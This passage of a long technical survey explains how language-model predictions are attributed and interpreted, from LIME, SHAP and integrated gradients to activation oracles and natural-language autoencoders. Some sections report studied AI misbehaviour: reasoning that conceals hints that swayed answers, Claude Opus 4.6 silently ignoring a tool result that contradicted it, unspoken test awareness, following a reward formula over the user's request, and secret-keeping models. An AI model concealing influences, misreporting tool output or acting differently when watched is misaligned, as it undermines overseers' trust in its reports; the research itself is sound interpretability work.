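Leave-one-out can also count one effect twice. The scores of −1 and −4 add up to −5, but "not good" scores only 2 points lower than an empty review. The interaction term, −3, disappears when either word is deleted, so both scores include it.

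### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for explaining any classifier, deletes many different combinations of words. For each altered copy of the text, it picks at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on every copy and gives each result a weight based on how close the copy is to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

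Here D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then fits a linear model h by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − h(z′))²,

where z′ is a list of 1s and 0s recording which words the copy keeps. The coefficients of h are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of words before the final fit.

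"Not good" has only four possible copies, including the original and the empty text. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, each one-word copy has 1/2, and the empty text has 1/10. The best linear fit is then

h = 2.5 − 0.4g − 3.4n.

This gives "not good" a score of −1.3, close to the true −1.5, but it gives an empty review 2.5 instead of 0.5. If all four copies had equal weight, the coefficients would be +0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". Whether "good" counts for or against a positive label therefore depends on how quickly the person setting up LIME makes the weights fall.

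Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the original model is far from linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the original on the altered copies of the input and reporting the result to the user.

LIME can still reveal serious faults. One classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94% of new examples. But LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A companion method, SP-LIME, selects a varied set of such explanations to represent the whole model.

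### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) objects that LIME's weights are guesswork. It introduces SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among the players who produced it.

For text, the calculation starts with an empty input and adds the words one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score across these orders. For the input "not good", adding "good" first raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5, an effect of +2. Adding it after "not" lowers the score from −0.5 to −1.5, an effect of −1. The average is +0.5. "Not" has an effect of −1 when it comes first and −4 when it comes second, so its average is −2.5.

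For a word i in a text whose words form the set F, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

| Attributions for "not good" | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −4 | −5 |
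| LIME, with the unequal weights above | −0.4 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
| Shapley values | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The two methods give "good" opposite signs because they compare different texts. Leave-one-out compares "not good" only with "not", where adding "good" lowers the score by 1. Shapley values average that comparison with one between "good" and an empty review, where "good" adds 2. Both results are correct. Someone who wants to know how removing "good" would change this review's score needs the −1. The +0.5 is a share of the 2-point difference between this review and an empty one, with the interaction split equally between the two words.

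Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the model's output, as they do here (0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5). An absent word must get a score of zero. And if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall. LIME's fit above breaks the first condition because it gives −1.3 instead of −1.5. The proof doesn't show that every explanation should meet these conditions, and leave-one-out scores are useful even though they need not add up to the model's output.

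SHAP also handles missing words differently. It averages the model's output over the inputs that could have occurred, given the remaining words, rather than deleting the missing word. The explanation of a single review therefore depends on other reviews. Suppose half of a shop's reviews contain "good", a tenth contain "not", and the two words occur independently. The SHAP value of "good" in "not good" is then +0.175. With the same model and the same review, it would be −0.125 if half of the reviews contained "not".

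Going through every set of words is impossible for long texts, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives a copy that keeps k of the M words a weight of

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the original on both. With these weights, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it includes every copy.

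### Anchors

A reader can't tell from LIME or SHAP scores which other texts they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows a LIME explanation in which "not" counts towards a positive label because the review says "not bad". The word doesn't have the same effect in all reviews, so the explanation could mislead a reader who applies it to others.

Their alternative explains a prediction with a rule. An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the same label, whatever happens to the rest of the text. The precision of a set A is

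prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where z is a randomly altered copy of x that keeps every word in A. The researchers require a precision of at least 0.95. If several sets qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the probability that a randomly altered copy contains all its words.

The search begins with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest estimated precision. It stops once the set almost certainly meets the threshold.

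The toy model labels every copy of "not good" that keeps "not" as negative, so "not" alone has a precision of 1. If the copies keep "not" half the time, "good" has a precision of only 0.5. The anchor is therefore "not". Anchors uses only labels, so it misses the effect of "good" on the score, as the tester who saw only labels did. In the researchers' own sentiment classifier, the anchors were "not bad" for a positive review and "not good" for a negative one, so that model evidently handled negation better than the toy model does.

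An anchor's precision is calculated from altered copies of one text, even though the anchor looks like a general rule. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a positive restaurant review whose anchor was "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. This doesn't mean that 97% of all reviews with these words are classified as positive, since a negative review such as "Not great, not fine, just bad" also contains all four.

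Lopardo and colleagues also found that the released software differs from the method in the 2018 paper. The paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but by default the software replaces each word outside the anchor with "UNK" half of the time. The anchor may therefore omit a word that occurs often, even if the prediction depends on it, because at least one copy usually survives. If a word appears six times, at least one copy remains in 98% of the altered texts.

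### The objection that altered texts are unnatural

Deleting words at random produces text that people would rarely write. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, imagine a classifier that judges every natural sentence correctly but reverses the sentiment when there is no verb. Given "The food was nice", a deletion method would find that "was" is crucial. This accurately describes how the classifier behaves on broken sentences but is misleading about how it handles real reviews.

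To find out how much deletion distorts text for a real model, they compared BERT's activations on 10,000 Wikipedia passages before and after deleting either one random sentence or the same number of words chosen at random. Deleting words scored 8.6 on a measure of the overall shift in activations, and deleting a sentence scored 4.1.

GUTEK removes whole sentences and fits a linear model to the results. This leaves far fewer combinations to test than removing individual words. Passages in one standard dataset average about 138 words and five sentences, so there are roughly 10⁴¹ ways to delete words but only about 34 ways to delete sentences.

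Rychener and colleagues tested GUTEK on models that judge whether a passage answers a question, and assumed that the important sentence was the one containing the answer. On one model, with ten altered copies per passage, GUTEK scored 89 out of 100 for identifying this sentence and LIME scored 38. With 100 copies, LIME reached 58. The test favours GUTEK because LIME scores words, so the researchers had to add up its word scores for each sentence. Removing whole sentences also gives less detail than removing words. "Not good" would get a single score of −2, which wouldn't show which word was responsible.

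Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them, as in the published version of Anchors, which substitutes similar words of the same part of speech. This keeps the text grammatical, but it measures a word's effect compared with a particular substitute rather than with no word at all. If a model treats "good" and "great" alike, swapping them has no effect, so "good" appears unimportant even if including it raises the score a lot.

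### Explaining generated text

All of these attribution methods explain a number, but a chatbot produces text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, the method in the ICX360 toolkit that can work with or without probabilities. With probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability per token of the original answer, given the altered prompt. With text alone, it uses a separate model to measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Either number can replace the sentiment score in leave-one-out, LIME or a Shapley calculation.

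Prompts can be much longer than reviews, and every altered copy requires another run of the model. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME changes only a few parts at a time and uses a fixed number of copies per part, such as ten, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of copies in total by default.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. For news summaries by DistilBart, a small model, MExGen's version of LIME scored 14.7, leave-one-out 14.1 and the SHAP software's default method for text 10.7. For the larger Flan-UL2, the scores were 21.3, 18.4 and 20.0. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, came close to the best score on DistilBart but had the worst on Flan-UL2. Because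 the test removes text, it can't show whether any of these rankings hold for natural inputs.

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on text similarity to be more faithful than those based on probabilities. They couldn't see how the model had worked, so their judgments are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. In the automated tests, the explanations based on probabilities held up best across different ways of measuring the change in output, and the researchers recommend using probabilities where they are available.

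Another problem for text-only methods is that two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this by sampling many answers. The method replaces a token with others of similar meaning and collects answers to the original and altered prompts. It then compares how much the original answers resemble each other with how much they resemble the new ones. If the new answers differ by more than chance would explain, the token matters. The method aims to approximate what a gradient would measure, but it needs only the model's text and a separate model to compare answers.

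In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. A coloured display of the scores alone would have made those words look important.

Checking whether the rankings are correct is harder because there are no reference answers. Rauba and colleagues compared the rankings for seven language models and found correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. They conclude that different models are sensitive to different words. Unreliable rankings would also produce low correlations, although the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did stabilize as the researchers collected more answers.

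### Counterfactual edits and CHIVE

A counterfactual edit is a change to the input made to see whether the output changes. The usual goal is to find the text x′ closest to the original x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). For "not good" in the toy model, that means deleting "not". For chatbots, the toolkit described by Wei and colleagues includes CELL, which rewrites parts of a prompt until the response changes in a chosen way, such as contradicting the original response.

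These searches start from an output that someone already wants to explain. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, which also finds the behaviour to investigate. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

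One investigation concerned a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first value, then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The explanation is that Gemma relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

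This is stronger evidence than a single changed answer, because a drop from 26 to 1 is very unlikely to be chance. Renaming the parameters also leaves a natural program that does the same thing, so the objection about unnatural text hardly applies. But the experiment doesn't show how Gemma processed the names, or how often it makes similar mistakes in other scripts.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the written explanations with caution because many are probably partly wrong or incomplete. They rely instead on the measured results, which they also use to test interpretability tools. They count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, count it as not changing the behaviour if the frequency moves by 15 points or less, and leave out the cases in between. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that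 shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A self-explanation is a model's own account of its output, written after the answer or, in step-by-step reasoning, before it. Madsen and colleagues rank explanations in ordinary language as the most abstract kind of instance explanation, and note that abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less accurately.

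One way to test a self-explanation is to ask the model for a counterfactual edit and check whether the edit changes its prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) applied this test to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, and classified the edited version. The tasks were judging film reviews and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another.

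Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the label. But this share measures only whether a model can write a similar text that it will classify differently. If an edit changes five words, the label may flip even though only one of them mattered.

In another version of the test, the models first had to identify the evidence for their label and then edit it. Their edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked, which made the explanations look more convincing. But the edits reversed the label less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

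Written reasoning needs a different test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to an answer. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user and information the model was not supposed to have. Across 41,832 runs, hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

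The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did. Young cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues that used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Which text the user can read also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

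The exact percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of test, points out that a model can mention a hint without using it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

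That is reasonable if faithfulness means only that the stated steps contributed to the answer, since every explanation leaves out some causes. But in these cases adding the hint changed the answer, so a user who asks why the model chose that answer would want the explanation to mention the hint.

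## Explaining one prediction from the model's internals

Someone who has a model's weights can find out which words matter without deleting any. Software can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input, trace the score back through the layers, or translate the model's activations into sentences. These methods are all open-box, but on the toy sentiment model the best-known ones give exactly the same scores as black-box methods.

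### Gradients

In the toy model, z = 0.5 + 2g − n − 3gn, the values of g and n are always 0 or 1, but the formula also works for fractions. Its gradients, the rates at which z changes with g and with n, are

∂z/∂g = 2 − 3n and ∂z/∂n = −1 − 3g.

For "not good", g and n are both 1, so the gradients are −1 for g and −4 for n. The gradient times input method multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, so "good" gets −1 and "not" gets −4, the same scores as with leave-one-out deletion.

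In a real language model, the method multiplies each number in a token's starting list, e₁, …, e_d, by its gradient and adds up the results:

Σ eₖ × ∂f/∂eₖ.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each word. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version that uses only the size of the gradient. This version measures how sensitive the output is to a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the score.

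A gradient only describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a review is so full of praise that its probability of being positive is already close to 1, the gradient of that probability can be close to 0 for every word.

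### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution is to start from a neutral input, called the baseline, and move in a straight line to the real one, averaging the gradient along the way. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution for part i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With an empty review as the baseline, g and n rise together from 0 to 1, so each equals α. The integral for "good" is ∫(2 − 3α)dα = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and for "not" it is ∫(−1 − 3α)dα = −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. These are the Shapley values from the previous section. They add up to −2, the difference between the scores of "not good" and an empty review.

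The attributions always add up to this difference, so users can check the calculation. Software usually can't solve the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were normally enough to get within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

The result depends on the baseline. Starting from the review "not" instead of an empty one would give "good" −1 and "not" 0, because only "good" changes along that line. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every number in each token's list to zero, although this doesn't correspond to any text a person could write.

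The method was applied to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. It showed that the model sensibly associated "how many" with numeric answers, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

Mathematicians have shown that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain sets of conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path from the baseline, so they don't show that a straight line is the right path for every question.

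### Why different access can give the same answer

The two gradient methods disagree about whether "good" raised or lowered the toy model's score, and each agrees with a different black-box method.

| Method | Access | Score: "good" | Score: "not" | Probability: "good" | Probability: "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | black-box | −1 | −4 | −0.20 | −0.74 |
| Gradient times input | open-box | −1 | −4 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
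| Shapley values | black-box | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.05 | −0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | open-box | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.12 | −0.56 |

A method's answer therefore depends more here on the comparison it makes than on the access it needs. Gradient times input, like leave-one-out, keeps "not" fully present. Integrated gradients also includes weaker versions of "not" in its average, much as Shapley values include the case without it.

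The exact match is special to this small model. Its formula is multilinear, meaning that no term contains the same variable twice. The gradient for "good" therefore stays constant as the word's value goes from 1 to 0, so it gives the exact effect of deleting the word.

A theorem by Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to calculate Shapley values, explains the other match. It gives the Shapley value of word i as

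φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(t, …, t) dt,

where f is the multilinear function that has the right score for every combination of whole words. The toy formula is already that function, so integrated gradients performs the same calculation.

The two methods give different results for most functions. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that they always agree only if the function is multilinear, apart from any terms that each depend on a single variable. Real networks rarely meet this condition. Even the toy model no longer meets it once the sigmoid function turns its score into a probability, so the last two columns of the table no longer match.

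Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the gap is larger. The output is the smaller of two numbers, the first of which rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit for the increase in the output, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. The researchers consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

### Relevance propagation

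Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's score and divides it among the activations in the layer before, then divides those shares among the layer before that, until it reaches the input. The total stays the same at every step, apart from any share that goes to the model's constants. If activation j is a weighted sum of earlier activations zᵢ, each of them receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ.

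Each activation gets a share proportional to its contribution. Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Transformers also multiply activations together, particularly in attention, so the method needs a rule for products. A version called AttnLRP divides the credit equally between the two factors. In the toy model, "good" gets 2 from its own term and half of the interaction's −3, for a total of +0.5. "Not" gets −1 and the other half, for a total of −2.5. These scores again match those from integrated gradients.

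An older version, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the other factor. If "not" were the attention weight in the toy model, "good" would get the whole interaction, and both words would score −1.

The credit each input receives can also depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) uses the product of 2, 3 and 4 as an example. If each multiplication splits its credit equally between its two inputs, (2 × 3) × 4 gives the numbers 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the whole product zero.

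The toy model has the same problem. Rewriting its formula as 0.5 + 2g − n(1 + 3g) leaves every review's score unchanged, but equal splitting now gives "not" −2 instead of −2.5. This might be acceptable to someone studying how a particular network calculates, but it is a serious flaw for someone who only wants to know how much a word affected the result.

In experiments on BERT models that classify film reviews, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, mainly because the two methods treat the middle and later layers differently. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete words in order of importance, so the choice between them depends partly on which test a researcher trusts.

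### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights control how much information each token takes from the others. They are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made scores for how much each token contributed to the prediction, and many researchers once presented them that way.

Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with attention added. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For individual predictions, they also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that the original weights could not be the reason for a prediction if other weights would have produced almost the same output.

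Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test was too easy to pass. A network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so changing them for one prediction at a time doesn't show that a working model could have used the alternatives. They found it harder to train complete models that imitated the original's predictions with different attention. They also found that on some of the datasets a model with equal attention on every word did about as well as the original, so those datasets couldn't be used to settle the question. They argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

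Their reply is a good answer to the search for alternative weights, but it doesn't show that attention weights are reliable. The model described earlier learned all its weights together, and it still used gender while putting almost no attention on words like "he" and "she".

Transformers make the problem worse because they have many layers of attention and many other components. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their matrices of attention weights. You et al. object that this ignores the information that attention moves and the small networks between attention steps. A token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Arras et al. add that attention weights usually aren't tied to a particular output, so the same weights would have to explain both why a review might be positive and why it might be negative.

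*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports that researchers now often treat attention as a way to visualise a model rather than a full explanation. In its small comparison on a sentiment classifier, attention rollout highlighted punctuation and a special marker token, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". This is weak evidence against attention, because the comparison relied partly on how plausible the explanations looked. The stronger argument against using attention weights alone is that they describe only part of the model's calculation.

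### Following the calculation through the layers

Attributions show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. The logit lens is a quick way to look at the steps in between. It takes the final table, U, that normally turns the last layer's activations into logits, and applies it to the activations hₗ from an earlier layer:

softmax(U hₗ).

The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer l. Repeating this for each layer shows the layer at which a word first becomes a likely answer. However, the method can only describe an activation as a mixture of single tokens. Early layers also may not store information in the form that the final table requires, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

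A word that appears in a middle layer may still have no effect on the output. Activation patching tests this directly. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes:

effect = f(x, with h replaced by h′) − f(x).

Suppose the toy model stores its interaction term as an activation. This activation is 0 in a run on "good", and copying that value into the run on "not good" raises the score by 3. Copying the value of the separate −n term instead raises the score by only 1, so the interaction matters more than the effect of "not" alone.

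The second input has to be chosen carefully because the measured effect depends on it, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the second input were "not" instead of "good", copying the −n term would change nothing, even if the term is important, because it has the same value in both runs.

Patching every activation one at a time would take far too long in a large model. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use gradients to estimate many effects at once. The method first breaks activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder can learn these features. The graph shows the features that were active for one input, with links for their estimated effects on each other and on the output.

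In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to study a mistake by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result.

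In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. Another feature, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, attention brought in information from both places, but the link from the earlier calculation was stronger. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result.

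This explanation is much more detailed than an attribution for each word, which might have included the numbers in the problem but wouldn't have shown that the model had already calculated an answer from them. The links are gradient-based estimates, though, so they can be wrong where the output responds sharply to larger changes but not to small ones. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether the answer changes to 492.

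### Activation oracles

Attribution graphs take expertise to read. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

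h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The double bars mean the length of the list, treated as a vector, so this formula scales every added activation to the length of the one already there. The same oracle can therefore read activations from different layers.

The oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the words before or after the activations. Training took about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

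The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier open-box method. When models had to follow hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle couldn't have simply copied the secrets from the prompts, because they didn't appear there as readable text.

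These scores also mean the oracle was often wrong. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gave an answer even when it had little evidence. A question can suggest a plausible answer, and the oracle may repeat that suggestion instead of using the activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these problems with better training questions and activations from several layers. On a benchmark where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also filtered out guesses by asking the oracle ten times and keeping only the answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. On a version of the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% for individual answers to 94.3%, but it left an answer for only about one case in five.

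### Natural-language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs someone to ask the right question. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without a question. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation h into a text z and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average value of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

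as small as possible. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training the verbaliser on summaries written by another model, which gives it a readable style to start from.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

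The two models could develop a private code, so the researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their points. These changes had little effect on the reconstruction, so most of the information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and the intervention sometimes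 produced odd text.

The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit didn't mention any particular answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

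The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

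In other tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without writing that it did. They sampled 50 descriptions from each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of conversations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its writing. The rate was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding conversations. These figures are useful for comparing sets of conversations, but they don't show how strongly the model suspected a test.

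### How far to trust the descriptions

Many details in the descriptions are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. But a separate language model that saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

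In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but it gave three different names, all invented. That is enough to distinguish the activation from most others, but the details would mislead anyone who believed them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects to the method mainly because successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes it correctly. An experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports this distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations than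 the descriptions were.

The objection correctly describes what the training rewards, but the rhyme and odd-number experiments provide separate evidence that some descriptions capture information the model uses. The percentages of false claims also overstate the problem. Lek and colleagues compare each claim with the text the model had read, so a correct statement about a word the model was planning to write could count as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

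Rewarding accuracy directly also helps. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this near the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. This is a reason not to judge these tools by reconstruction alone, since the information that best identifies an activation isn't always the information that helps a researcher.

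An accurate description of an activation may still not explain the model's answer. It might correctly mention both a user's phrase and the model's later mistake without showing that the phrase caused the mistake. In their CHIVE experiments, Karvonen and colleagues examined autoencoder descriptions in cases where changing the prompt was known to change the behaviour. The descriptions stated the causal connection in only 0.6% of these cases.

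## Describing behaviour over a dataset from inputs and outputs alone

To find out how often a model mishandles negation, a developer has to run it on many inputs and summarise the results, because an explanation of why it labelled one review negative doesn't show how common the error is. With black-box access, the summary can be a failure rate, a rule, a simpler model or a description in plain English.

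### Challenge sets and minimal pairs

The usual summary of a model's behaviour over a dataset is its accuracy on examples it didn't see in training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that high accuracy can hide frequent errors on particular kinds of sentence. They tested versions of BERT and a similar encoder, RoBERTa, trained to classify film reviews. BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% accurate on ordinary review sentences containing negation, but BERT misclassified 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

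Each challenge set focuses on one particular difficulty. Its designers control exactly what the inputs contain, but these sets are often small and unlike real text.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "good" and "not good". The toy sentiment model labels both of these correctly. It also gives "bad" and "not bad" different labels, but both are wrong, because "bad" scores 0.5 and "not bad" scores −0.5. A test that only counted label changes would not detect these errors.

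### CheckList

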